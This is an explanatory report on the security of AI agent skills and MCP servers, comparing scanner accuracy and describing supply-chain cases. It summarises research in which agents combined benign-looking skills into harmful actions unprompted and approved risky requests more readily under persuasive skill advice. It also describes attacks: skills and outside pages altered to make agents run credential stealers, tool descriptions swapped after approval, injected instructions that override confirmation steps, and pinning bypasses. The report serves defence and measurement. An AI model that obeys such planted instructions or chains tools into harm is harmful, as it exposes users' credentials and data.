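Pandey and colleagues instead had a language model read the files of each skill in a different sample. It found evidence that half of the skills could run commands, 31% could use the network and 13% could access credentials. They then had an agent try nearly all the skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and saw it run a shell command with only about one in twelve. One session uses only part of a skill, so this probably understates how many skills run commands in practice.

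### What the final badge does not tell users

SkillSpector often warns about excessive permissions. Koc and colleagues counted its warnings by category and by ClawHub's final verdict. The table shows five of the categories, leaving out the few skills judged malicious:

| SkillSpector category | Skills with this warning | Share judged clean | Share judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Least Privilege | 9,641 | 48% | 52% |
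| MCP Tool Poisoning | 5,084 | 32% | 68% |
| Data Exfiltration | 2,192 | 55% | 45% |
| Dangerous Code Execution | 1,629 | 19% | 81% |
| Privilege Escalation | 792 | 33% | 67% |

"MCP Least Privilege" was the most common warning. Of the skills that received it, ClawHub judged 4,593 clean and 5,047 suspicious. Warnings about dangerous code, by contrast, went mostly to skills that ClawHub judged suspicious.

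Many of the 4,593 clean skills may resemble granola, the meeting-notes skill that is open about its broad access. But users cannot tell from the word "clean" which permission the warning concerned, or whether ClawHub's reviewing model classified the warning as mistaken or the access as justified. The counts also do not show how many warnings were correct.

Pandey and colleagues measured malicious intent separately from exposure, the amount of harm a skill's powers could do. They found 1,306 skills with high or critical exposure and a benign verdict, about four times the 315 flagged skills at those levels. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed attacks, so most of the benign verdicts were probably right about intent. The researchers work mainly for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside group had evaluated it.

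### How often scanners flag excessive permissions

Wu and colleagues tested seven tools on 200 skills from public marketplaces, using GPT-5.1 for the tools that needed a language model. Two people examined each skill, and a third reviewed any disagreement. They labelled half of the skills over-privileged, meaning that at least one action went beyond what a user's task required.

| Tool | Over-privileged skills flagged | Other skills flagged |
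|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | 95% | 6% |
| MalSkills | 86% | 12% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 81% | 26% |
| Caterpillar | 62% | 41% |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 45% | 37% |
| MASB | 19% | 28% |
| Nova-Proximity | 14% | 32% |

MASB and Nova-Proximity flagged fewer of the over-privileged skills than of the others, so their flags were misleading here. The six existing tools mainly look for malicious skills. The comparison scored each skill as a whole, so some of their correct flags may have been for reasons unrelated to permissions. SkillScope is the researchers' own tool, and they labelled the skills by the same definition it uses. The test did not include SkillSpector or ClawHub's combined verdict.

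SkillScope first compares the actions in a skill's instructions and code with its stated purpose. It then writes realistic user requests and runs the skill with and without each suspicious action. It counts an action as unnecessary if the task still succeeds without it. When the researchers replaced these runs with a model's judgement of the files, the tool missed 18 of the 100 over-privileged skills instead of 5, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 25.

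In a larger survey, SkillScope confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. A manual check of 300 of these supported about 94% of the results. The 9.6% rate is far below the 85% of ClawHub skills that showed some sign of a privilege, as expected if most skills with privileges need them. The excessive actions involved written instructions in 5,541 skills and scripts in 1,498, with some skills in both groups, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of the cases.

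### Permissions that grow after installation

An MCP server can gain new tools after a user connects to it. Almost all hosts make new tools available to the agent automatically, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). If a server for managing code adds a tool that deletes repositories, the agent can use it without the user's approval. Most hosts also lack an easy way to limit an agent to a safe selection of tools. GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, so a user who needs only a few may give the agent many more.

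Permissions can also build up in the host's settings. Gandhi and colleagues note that if a user has chosen "always allow" for a shell command, a skill can have the agent run it without another prompt. A skill installed months later could use that permission, and a scan of the skill's files would not show that the permission exists.

### Extensions that are harmful only together

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested whether skills that seem safe alone can cause harm together. They built 150 pairs in simulated environments. One skill in each pair could only find things, such as files or devices, and the other could change them. The researchers counted a trial as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on the item found by the first and this caused a harmful change. They ran each case five times with each of nine models:

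| Condition | Average share of harmful trials | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% |
| Only the finding skill | 0% | 0% |
| Only the changing skill | 1.4% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Both skills, ordinary request | 33.6% | 0–91.5% |
| Both skills, request that specifies the steps | 35.9% | 0.7–92.5% |

Many models combined the skills in a harmful way even though the ordinary request did not tell them to. Harm rates with this request varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm, while DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials. GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1%, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-5.4, so newer models were not always safer.

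Another experiment tested whether background information made agents more likely to approve risky requests. Across ten models and 118 cases, agents approved 15.7% of requests when given unrelated information, 27.0% when given an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% when another skill gave strongly worded advice. The rise to 27.0% is weak evidence about the effect of combining skills, because no other skill gave advice in that condition. In 52 cases that met a stricter standard, agents approved 18.4% of requests when another skill reported plain findings, compared with 35.1% when they had the task description alone. A third experiment, on skills that endorse other skills, found a much larger effect.

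Gandhi and colleagues' scanner also looks for such combinations before an agent runs them. It maps how skills could pass information through files, settings or the agent's conversation, and uses a language model to suggest links that fixed rules miss. The team adapted Xie and colleagues' benchmark into 668 risky sets of skills and 657 others:

| Method | Risky sets caught | Other sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
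| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| SkillsGuard, most sensitive setting | 99.3% | 32.6% |
| Language model without a map of links | 98.4% | 55.1% |

Scanners can therefore detect dangerous combinations, at least on this benchmark. Some of the harmless sets were probably easy to classify because they paired skills from unrelated cases. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, the fixed rules alone found only 54.7% of the risky sets, so most of the scanner's advantage over simple rules came from the language model.

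The scanner found only two dangerous combinations among the 1,587 GitHub skills it had also checked individually. One paired a skill that reads old conversations with one that sends Slack messages, and the other could expose an access token. None of the four skills had a confirmed problem of its own. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in content the agent would read, the attacks worked in 20 of 48 trials across two agents. Such combinations may be rare, but the researchers did not measure how many the scanner missed in this collection.

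A registry can't easily put this result on a badge, because it depends on what else the user has installed. ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 could form about 2.1 billion pairs, not counting larger groups or skills from elsewhere. Checking the combination on the user's own computer before they add a skill would be more practical.

A single skill can also combine capabilities that are dangerous together. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills that could reach private data, read untrusted content and send information out. They suggest that registries have people review these skills first, because there are few enough to read by hand. They did not observe any of the 628 leaking data.

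### Whether limits set by the host work better

A host can block an action regardless of what the extension's files contain, so it does not need to know the author's intent. It can also judge each tool call separately. For example, Claude Code's Auto mode uses a classifier to block irreversible or destructive calls, according to *Ajar* (2026).

*AgentBound* (2025) proposes giving each MCP server a list of permissions, which the host enforces. The researchers generated these lists automatically and asked the servers' developers to check them. The developers found no missing permissions, but only 80.9% of the listed ones were correct, so automatic lists can grant more than a server needs. If a list omits a permission, the system prompts the user when the server tries to use it.

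The controls can add little computing time. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured a simple file-copying task that took about 2.3 milliseconds. Most of the controls added about 0.3 milliseconds or less, though one added more than 7. Blocked work was a bigger problem than the delay. Two stricter controls, which took account of what the agent had already read, stopped unwanted copies of sensitive data, but they also stopped the agent from sending an unrelated note after reading something sensitive and from making a legitimate private copy.

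This is a particular problem when skills are combined. A user may allow an agent to read conversations and to send messages without wanting it to send those conversations to anyone. Separate permissions for reading and sending do not express that restriction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that hosts also need to limit details such as the recipient and the data sent. It also argues that researchers should measure wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

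Wu and colleagues found that when an excessive action was removed from a skill, agents could complete only 58% of 249 legitimate tasks. Adding instructions about when the action was appropriate instead let agents complete all 249 and reduced the number of excessive actions by 89%. These instructions work only if the agent follows them.

Gandhi and colleagues count an instruction to ask for confirmation as only a partial fix, because a prompt injection could make the agent ignore it. In the Slack case, they recommended replacing the message-sending skill with one that used a separate tool, so the user could have the host require approval for every message without requiring it for every shell command. Across 55 confirmed problems, their recommended fixes stopped the attack in all three trials and preserved the tested task in 47 cases. For 21 of the 55, the recommended fix included changing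 the host's settings.

### What trial runs add

Trial runs in a sandbox can help catch permission problems as well as deliberate attacks. *SkillSentry* (2026) uses these runs to judge whether a skill caused an effect and whether that effect went beyond what the skill advertised.

Trials also miss things that a scan of the files finds. Pandey and colleagues compared the two methods on the same skills, counting those with at least one finding about risky capabilities or exposure:

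| Found by | Skills |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 978 |
| Reading the files only | 1,653 |
| Running the skill only | 708 |

Most skills had only one trial and no comparison run without the skill, so some of the 708 may reflect the test agent's own behaviour. The trials also missed a group of skills whose setup scripts make lasting changes to the agent's configuration, because the skills' instructions didn't lead the agent to run those scripts.

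Trials also take more computation. In Wu and colleagues' test, SkillScope used an average of 46,690 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per skill, including those used to rewrite skills. At that rate, checking ClawHub's 65,175 listings once would take about 3 billion tokens. The actual figure would probably be lower, because half of the test skills were over-privileged and needed more work. A registry could reuse each skill's results until that skill changed.

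The result also depends on which agent the registry uses. *The Devil Wears Markdown* notes that the test agent decides which permitted actions to attempt, so a cautious agent may never trigger the behaviour the trial is meant to reveal. With the ordinary request, a registry that tested Xie and colleagues' pairs using Claude Opus 4.5 would have seen no harm, even though the same pairs caused harm in nine of ten trials with DeepSeek-V4.

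## What does a clean result mean in a large registry?

Very few skills are deliberately malicious, so even if a scanner catches almost none of them, nearly every skill it passes will be free of deliberate malice. A user needs to know how much a clean result lowers the risk of installing a skill, which depends on how many harmful skills the scanner misses and on what counts as harmful. Two reviewers checked a sample of ClawHub skills that three scanners had all passed, and decided that about a quarter still had a problem worth a human's attention.

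### A worked example with 100,000 skills

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 skills and 300 of them are malicious. A user who installs one at random has a 0.30% chance of getting a malicious skill, or 1 in 333. The table shows what happens if the user installs only skills that a particular scanner has passed. VirusTotal's error rates come from *MalSkillBench*, and the others come from the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

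| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills passed | Malicious share of passed skills | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 300 | 0.30% | – | – |
| ClawHub's static scanner | 7.4% | 0% | 278 | 0.28% | 0 | 100% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 235 | 0.24% | 100 | 39% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 15 | 0.02% | 17,747 | 2% |
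| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 21 | 0.02% | 6,281 | 4% |

A pass from ClawHub's static scanner would be correct 99.7% of the time, but a user who ignored the badge would be almost as safe. A pass from skill-vetter lowers the risk to about 1 in 4,450, but about 96% of the skills it flags are harmless.

A simple formula gives the effect of a clean result on the odds that a skill is malicious:

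odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

For ClawHub's static scanner, the multiplier is 0.926 ÷ 1, so a clean result lowers the odds that a skill is malicious by only 7%. For skill-vetter, it is 0.07 ÷ 0.937, which lowers those odds by more than 92%. The multiplier doesn't depend on how common malicious skills are, so it is a better measure of the badge than the share of passed skills that are harmless.

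The risk that remains after a clean result depends on how common malicious skills are. The example uses 0.3% because ClawHub's automated review judged 206 of 67,453 skills malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found a lower share, 0.16%, or 0.10% counting only the cases that Yang and colleagues confirmed. Koi's audit during the ClawHavoc campaign found a much higher share, about 12%. At that rate, skill-vetter would pass 840 malicious skills in a registry of 100,000. Two-thirds of its flags would be correct, but 1.0% of its clean listings would be malicious, about 45 times the share in the example.

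The example also assumes that a scanner performs as well in a registry as it did in the test, which is doubtful. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 caught only 29% of the attacks in SkillSafetyBench, the set that Yang and colleagues kept for a final check. At that rate, it would pass 213 of the 300 malicious skills, and 0.23% of the skills it passed would be malicious, not much better than with no scanner. The example's false-positive rate may also be too low, because the researchers left out skills with honest authors but risky behaviour, which scanners are more likely to flag.

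### Why scanners flag different skills

Reliable scanners would mostly flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners' results for the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's snapshot of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8%. Of those, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. Just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry, had flags from all three. OpenClaw had expected the results to mostly overlap.

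| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flags that no other scanner shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 81% |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 35% |
| ClawHub's static scanner | 4,434 | 6.6% | 18% |

Much of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags so many skills. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the two would have agreed on only 16% of the skills that either flagged. The 81.9% figure therefore overstates how much the scanners disagree.

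VirusTotal and the static scanner flag similar numbers of skills, so comparing them is more informative. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged 586, or 6.5%. If each had flagged the same number of skills at random, they would both have flagged about 340.

The scanners disagree partly because VirusTotal checks for known malware, while SkillSpector checks a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. A skill with ordinary instructions can contain a known password stealer, and one with no suspicious files can request access to a whole disk. Among the real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways.

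The flags also mean different things. A SkillSpector warning, for example, may reflect only how much access a skill has. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry needs several kinds of scanner because each covers a different part of the risk.

The published dataset cannot show which scanner was right about a given skill, because it contains no human labels and the final verdicts came from ClawScan, which had access to the scanners' results. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labeled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. This might mean that VirusTotal is better at finding malicious skills, or that ClawScan gives more weight to VirusTotal's warnings.

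Of the 31,853 skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, ClawScan still classified about one in six as suspicious or malicious.

The same pattern appears on skills.sh. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 of its skills: the registry's own three, Cisco's skill-scanner and an analysis by OpenAI's GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills. For 72% of those, only one scanner raised a flag, and all five flagged just 33. One warning beside two passes is therefore an ordinary result on skills.sh, and a user can't tell from the count alone whether the warning is a mistake.

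### What human reviewers found in skills that passed

Xiong and Zhang had people check the scanners' results. They started with 61,990 ClawHub listings that had a clear result from VirusTotal, a static scanner and an LLM-based scanner. They kept only skills whose current files matched an archived copy from March 2026, so that the reviewers would see the same files the scanners had checked. This left 276 skills. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154.

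Two reviewers with experience in software security independently labelled 180 of the 276 skills, including 100 that every scanner had passed. They did not see the scanners' results, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the labels to represent all 276.

The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, for example about privacy, money or the integrity of the user's data. They did not flag a skill merely for having access to something sensitive if it disclosed that access and had adequate safeguards. This standard is much broader than "malicious" and probably closer to what a cautious user wants to know.

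The last column below follows from the published rates, except for the 24.16% in the bottom row, which Xiong and Zhang report themselves.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Passed skills that still merited a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 276 skills) | – | – | 39% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.5% | 36% |
| Static scanner | 21.67% | 4.6% | 34% |
| LLM-based scanner | 61.06% | 18.7% | 23% |
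| All three scanners pass the skill | – | – | 24.16% |

A pass from VirusTotal or the static scanner made little difference to the chance that a skill had a problem. A pass from the LLM-based scanner lowered that chance from 39% to 23%, which is useful but still leaves nearly one in four skills with a problem. Also passing the other two scanners did not lower it further. About 25 skills in the pool passed the LLM-based scanner but were flagged by one of the others, and only four or five of them merited a flag.

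The audit shows that a skill can be free of malware and still have a problem that a careful reader would raise. But the 24.16% does not mean that a quarter of ClawHub's clean skills are dangerous. The pool contained fewer than one in 200 of the listings that all three scanners covered, and it left out every skill that was new or had changed since March. The figure also depends on how serious the two reviewers thought a problem had to be to need attention.

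Some skills that get past registries are also malicious in the strict sense. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a new scanner on skills from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious. Nearly nine in ten of those 400 stole data, and 262 were previously unreported skills listed in ClawHub, skills.sh or Skills Directory, which all say they scan their listings. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings, and some of the skills may have carried a warning when the researchers found them.

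### How many warnings are false alarms

Yang and colleagues also collected the audit reports that ClawHub publishes. SkillSpector reported at least one finding for 91.4% of 84,560 skills and recommended against installing 45.8% of them. AI-Infra-Guard reported a high or critical finding for 28.0% of 83,473 skills.

SkillSpector advises against installing almost half of all skills on ClawHub, but ClawHub judges only about 0.3% malicious, so nearly all of these warnings concern skills whose authors probably mean no harm. Some of the warnings are still reasonable, as with granola, the meeting-notes skill that openly requests broad access. But when warnings are this common, users have little reason to take any particular one seriously.

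To find out what causes false alarms, Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block harmless skills in their test:

| Cause | Share of findings | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 36% | A phone-call skill sends its access key to the service that issued the key |
| Code that looks exploitable | 19% | A script runs a command using only the user's own input |
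| Mismatch between stated scope and behaviour | 12% | A skill does not declare its permissions |
| Text that resembles an injected instruction | 10% | A skill directs the agent to start the next stage without asking |
| Installing software or running outside code | 9% | A skill uses a developer tool's official installation command |
| Incomplete inspection | 6% | The scanner cannot read some of the code |
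| Other | 7% | A trading skill lacks a warning about financial risk |

Most of these alarms occur because the scanner flags actions that attackers use without checking whether the skill needs them. For example, a skill that connects to an online service usually has to read an access key, which is a kind of password. Of the findings about credentials and local data, 47% concerned this kind of normal exchange with a service, and another 39% concerned routine handling of local files, such as reading settings.

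Of the findings about exploitable code, 45% arose because a scanner misinterpreted the text, for instance by treating an example in the documentation as a command that would run. Only 1% involved input that an attacker could control.

Counting all of these findings as errors somewhat understates how useful the scanners are. In 43% of the findings about mismatched scope, the skill overstated what it did or had broader permissions than it needed. Neither problem is evidence of malice, so a test of malware detection counts these findings as false alarms, but a user worried about capability escalation would want to know about them.

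Legitimate security tools are especially likely to set off a scanner. *SkillsMetric* (2026) used fixed rules to score the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate tools for penetration testing, virus scanning and similar work, which contain the same commands and file paths as an attack. Ordinary documentation can also set off scanners. *SkillGate* (2026) tested 1,500 harmless skill files and found that two rule-based scanners flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of them because they matched security-related words. Another scanner, which used a language model, flagged only 0.7%, but mainly because it rarely flagged anything.

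The project around a skill can explain many warnings. Many skills on skills.sh and GitHub are part of a larger software project, but scanners usually read them alone. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and gave a language model the surrounding project's documentation and up to three of its files. They still considered only 15 of the 2,887 cases suspicious (0.52%). The analysis cost about $24, so a registry could afford to run it regularly.

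The 0.52% figure probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The method relies on whether the project looks suspicious, and an attacker can write convincing documentation. Two people checked 18 of the projects and found all of them benign, but a sample that small could contain no malicious projects even if 15% of all the projects were malicious. The method also needs a public code repository, so the researchers could not apply it to ClawHub's own listings.

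### Whether combining scanners helps

Since scanners flag different skills, combining their results might seem an easy way to improve them. A registry could warn users whenever any scanner raises a flag. In Xiong and Zhang's pool, the published rates imply the following:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the LLM-based scanner does | 61% | 19% |
| Flag if any of the three scanners does | 65% | 31% |

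Adding two scanners would catch four or five more skills that merited a flag, but it would also raise about 20 more false alarms. If the scanners' misses had been unrelated, recall would have risen to 77%. It rose much less because the scanners tended to miss the same skills, even though their flags rarely overlap.

The any-flag rule also works badly when the registry judges a bundle of skills together. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19% of skills on skills.sh had been flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of code repositories contained at least one flagged skill. A plugin that packages many skills would have the same problem, because each additional skill is another chance of a false alarm.

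The opposite rule, to warn only when scanners agree, removes most false alarms but misses most attacks. *MalSkillBench* tested both rules by combining a strong skill scanner with a scanner for software packages and a detector for prompt injection. With Sentry's as the skill scanner, flagging a skill if any of the three tools did could raise recall from 98.4% to 100%, but the false-positive rate rose from 23% to 99.6%. Requiring all three to agree cut the false-positive rate to 1.2–1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%.

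The benchmark's explanation is that neither added tool compares a skill's actions with its purpose, and counting votes cannot add that comparison. The test provides less evidence about combining several scanners all built for skills, which might do better.

Adding scanners can also have no effect. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested scanners for AI model files, a different kind of download that can also contain harmful code. One scanner alone flagged all 70 groups of malicious files and 60 of the 65 harmless groups. Adding two more scanners changed neither number.

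Using scanners in stages works better than counting their votes. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner in which several checks look for possible problems, but none can mark a skill as safe. A final review of the evidence then determines which problems to report.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* also describes a staged system, which combines fixed rules, a trial run and a reviewing model. It matched the recall of Cisco's scanner run with a language model, but wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless skills, compared with 40 for Cisco's. The two systems differed in other ways, so staging may not account for the whole improvement.

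Even these results would leave a large registry with many false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 5 in 60 harmless skills would wrongly flag about 8,300 in the registry of 100,000. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner had a 4.2% false-positive rate on SkillTrustBench. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 4,200 skills, and only 6% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at a recall of 93%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.28%. Until then, if a registry blocks every flagged skill or shows a warning on it, most of the skills affected will be harmless.

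## Does a badge stay true after an extension changes?

A scan covers an extension as it was when scanned, so the badge may be out of date by the time someone installs or uses the extension. In July 2026, a family of skills on skills.sh turned malicious six days after it first appeared there and stayed available for another three weeks. Registries can scan again and users can refuse updates, but neither step covers everything an extension may load while it runs.

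### What can change after a scan

The most obvious change is a new version, which goes to everyone who installs or updates the extension after the publisher releases it. Some registries only point to a GitHub repository, so the files can change without anyone resubmitting them to the registry. Holzbauer and colleagues warn that if a repository's owner abandons an account name and someone else registers it, such a registry's listing may lead to the new owner's files.

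The operator of an MCP server can also change its tool descriptions after a user has approved them, which security researchers call a "rug pull". According to *ETDI* (2025), host applications typically remember that the user approved a tool, often by its name, and do not recheck the full description before each call. If the name stays the same, the application may not ask the user to approve the tool again. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reports that applications did not alert users to changed descriptions. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that the protocol also has no way to fix a tool description to a particular version.

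An extension's behaviour can also change while its files and descriptions stay the same, because it may depend on outside content. A skill might tell the agent to read a web page, install a package or use another skill. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills listed on SkillsMP in June 2026. They found that 22.25% directly used an outside service, such as an MCP server, 15.48% used a software package and 8.92% used another skill. Someone else usually controls that content, and *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) warns that the content can include its own instructions and can change after the user has decided to trust the skill.

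### How often skills change

Many skills never change, but edits to the others often come close together. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected skills from GitHub repositories active between September 2025 and April 2026. About a third had no substantive change after creation. Among 84,200 skills with longer histories, 83.1% of successive edits came within a week of each other, and only 6.0% came more than a month apart.

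More than half of the 84,200 skills had fewer than five edits after their creation, and 4% had more than 20, so the 83% figure does not mean that 83% of skills change every week. Huang and colleagues think developers rapidly adjust a skill after early use and then leave it alone. A badge is therefore most likely to go out of date soon after a skill appears, unless an attacker deliberately waits longer.

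Most edits are ordinary maintenance. In a subset of 5,628 frequently edited skills, about half of the changes improved something that already worked. A registry that treated every change as suspicious would mostly delay honest developers. But new versions are not necessarily safer, since scanners rarely gave a skill a lower risk rating after its developer edited it for security reasons.

### The postmark-mcp package

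In September 2025, someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the email service Postmark. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and that the publisher was impersonating it. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 sent a copy of every email to an outside server. Even an accurate scan of the previous version would not have helped someone who installed the update.

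The security company Koi found the change after its own monitoring system flagged the new version. Neither Koi nor Postmark mentions a registry badge. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming 20% of the downloads were in active use. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Nobody has confirmed how many organisations lost emails.

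Koi also described the package as a trusted part of developers' daily work, but it may not have existed long enough for that. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the publisher uploaded it on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September. If these dates are right, the fifteen clean versions cover only two days.

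Postmark's statement supports Koi's account of what the package did. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) adds less support, because it credits Koi's technology chief with the discovery and says the change was "reportedly" made.

The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it installed. In June 2026, nine months after the warning, Jia and colleagues still found a skill that referred to postmark-mcp, and other skills in the same repository depended on that skill. The reference probably no longer led to a working download.

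### AIR's demonstration skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR described an experiment with a skill that offered to build web pages. The skill sent the agent to an outside page for setup instructions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR submitted the skill to scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and to those used by skills.sh, and that all of them marked it safe. After people installed the skill, AIR changed the outside page so that agents would download and run a small program. The program only sent the user's email address to AIR.

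The skill's own files did not need to change, so a badge tied to those exact files would still have looked current. The scanners had checked the files AIR submitted, which did not include the page that agents later followed.

AIR said the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this number to AIR, and no one else has confirmed it. AIR had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The Hacker News still considered the underlying weakness real, and noted that others had independently shown that scanners overlook content behind outside links. The experiment is good evidence that a clean result can miss a later change, but weak evidence about how many people such an attack would reach.

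### Cloned skills on skills.sh

The case that Zenity Labs reported in August 2026 involved real theft. An attacker had copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the following dates, all in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still harmless |
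| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious instructions to the skills |
| 13 July | The attacker publishes a related malicious package on PyPI, and defenders identify it in under two hours |
| 20 July | The attacker publishes another package on PyPI, and defenders identify it within an hour |
| 2 August | skills.sh and GitHub remove the skills, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The malicious instructions led agents to run a program that collected passwords, access keys and other credentials. By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people, since one user could install several of the skills or the same skill several times.

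On 11 July, the registry's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills, so most of the 1.7 million installs were probably recorded after the skills had turned malicious. The update put new users at risk as well as existing ones, because the registry kept offering the malicious version for 22 days.

Zenity Labs does not report what the scan results on skills.sh showed during that time. The registry may have kept displaying results from the harmless version, or its scanners may have examined the new version and missed the attack. A fresh scan would have solved only the first problem.

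Other evidence supports parts of this account. Amazon's scanning service and an independent researcher had reported the related PyPI packages in July, and archived copies of skills.sh show the skills on its trending list. But the account of the removal comes from Zenity Labs, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that the company sells agent security. Zenity presented the research alongside its own new tool, which runs skills in a test environment.

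Zenity (2026) described another malicious skill that had passed 250,000 installs and gone undetected for several months. The company does not say whether the skill was harmless when it first appeared, so the attack may have been missed from the start rather than added in a later change.

### Malicious skills that ClawHub had missed

A badge can also be wrong from the start. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Another presented itself as a financial adviser but steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before anyone else.

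ClawHub showed passing results for some of these skills. It gave a Pass to one of two malicious skills for stock traders and had no verdict on the other. Its audit page also showed an overall pass for a third skill, which another security company, JFrog, had publicly identified as malicious in March. That skill was still available in mid-May, at least six weeks later.

Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, but its findings have outside support. JFrog had already reported one of the five skills, and OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts that Unit 42 named. Unit 42 reported the failures it found but not how many malicious skills ClawHub had correctly blocked, so the study does not give a miss rate. It also covers a period before ClawHub added NVIDIA's scanner in June.

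In these cases, the automated checks failed to recognise attacks that were already there, so a more recent date on the badge would not have helped. But the financial adviser also took its product links from a website that the publisher controlled, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without releasing a new version.

### What each remedy covers

Registries and host applications have several ways to deal with later changes, and each covers a different part of the problem:

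| Remedy | New version of the files | Changed tool description | Changed outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a version by its hash | Keeps it out until the user accepts an update | Detects it if the hash covers the description | Does not detect it |
| Signing | Shows which publisher released it | Shows who issued it, if the publisher signs descriptions | Does not detect it |
| Rescanning | May detect harm in the new files | May detect harm if the scanner reconnects to the server | May detect harm if the scanner opens the content |
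| Dating the badge | Shows that the scan covered an older version | Shows only how old the scan is | Shows only how old the scan is |

### Fixing a version by its hash

Pinning a version means recording the hash, or fingerprint, of the approved files and refusing any others. A user who had pinned the fifteenth version of postmark-mcp would not have received the harmful update.

In August 2026, Red Hat (2026) warned that people who reinstalled a Claude Code plugin got whatever was in the repository at the time, with no check against an approved version. Some marketplaces do pin plugins to a specific version. But Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that in September 2026 AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass pinning in four major coding agents, and that two of them had fixes but GitHub Copilot did not.

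A skill pinned to one version can still load outside content that changes. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers record the exact version and source of each skill or package they reuse, as many software projects already do in a "lockfile". This would be a big change, since only 20.12% of the skills they studied stated even their own version. Names are a poor substitute, because 58.73% of the skills shared their name with at least one other. Remote services are even harder to pin, because their operators can replace the program without changing its address.

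The same mechanism that blocks a malicious update also blocks a fix. Copying a skill into another repository has a similar effect. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reconstructed 2.19 million cases in which a GitHub repository acquired a skill, and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. Earlier research found that copied code files received security fixes from their source in 47% to 84% of cases. If a developer fixes a dangerous instruction in a skill, most copies will probably keep the old one.

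Seddik therefore recommends that platforms distribute references to specific versions instead of loose copies. A user could then stay on an approved version but still learn that a newer one exists. Before accepting the update, someone would again have to review it and judge whether the skill is safe.

### Signing an extension

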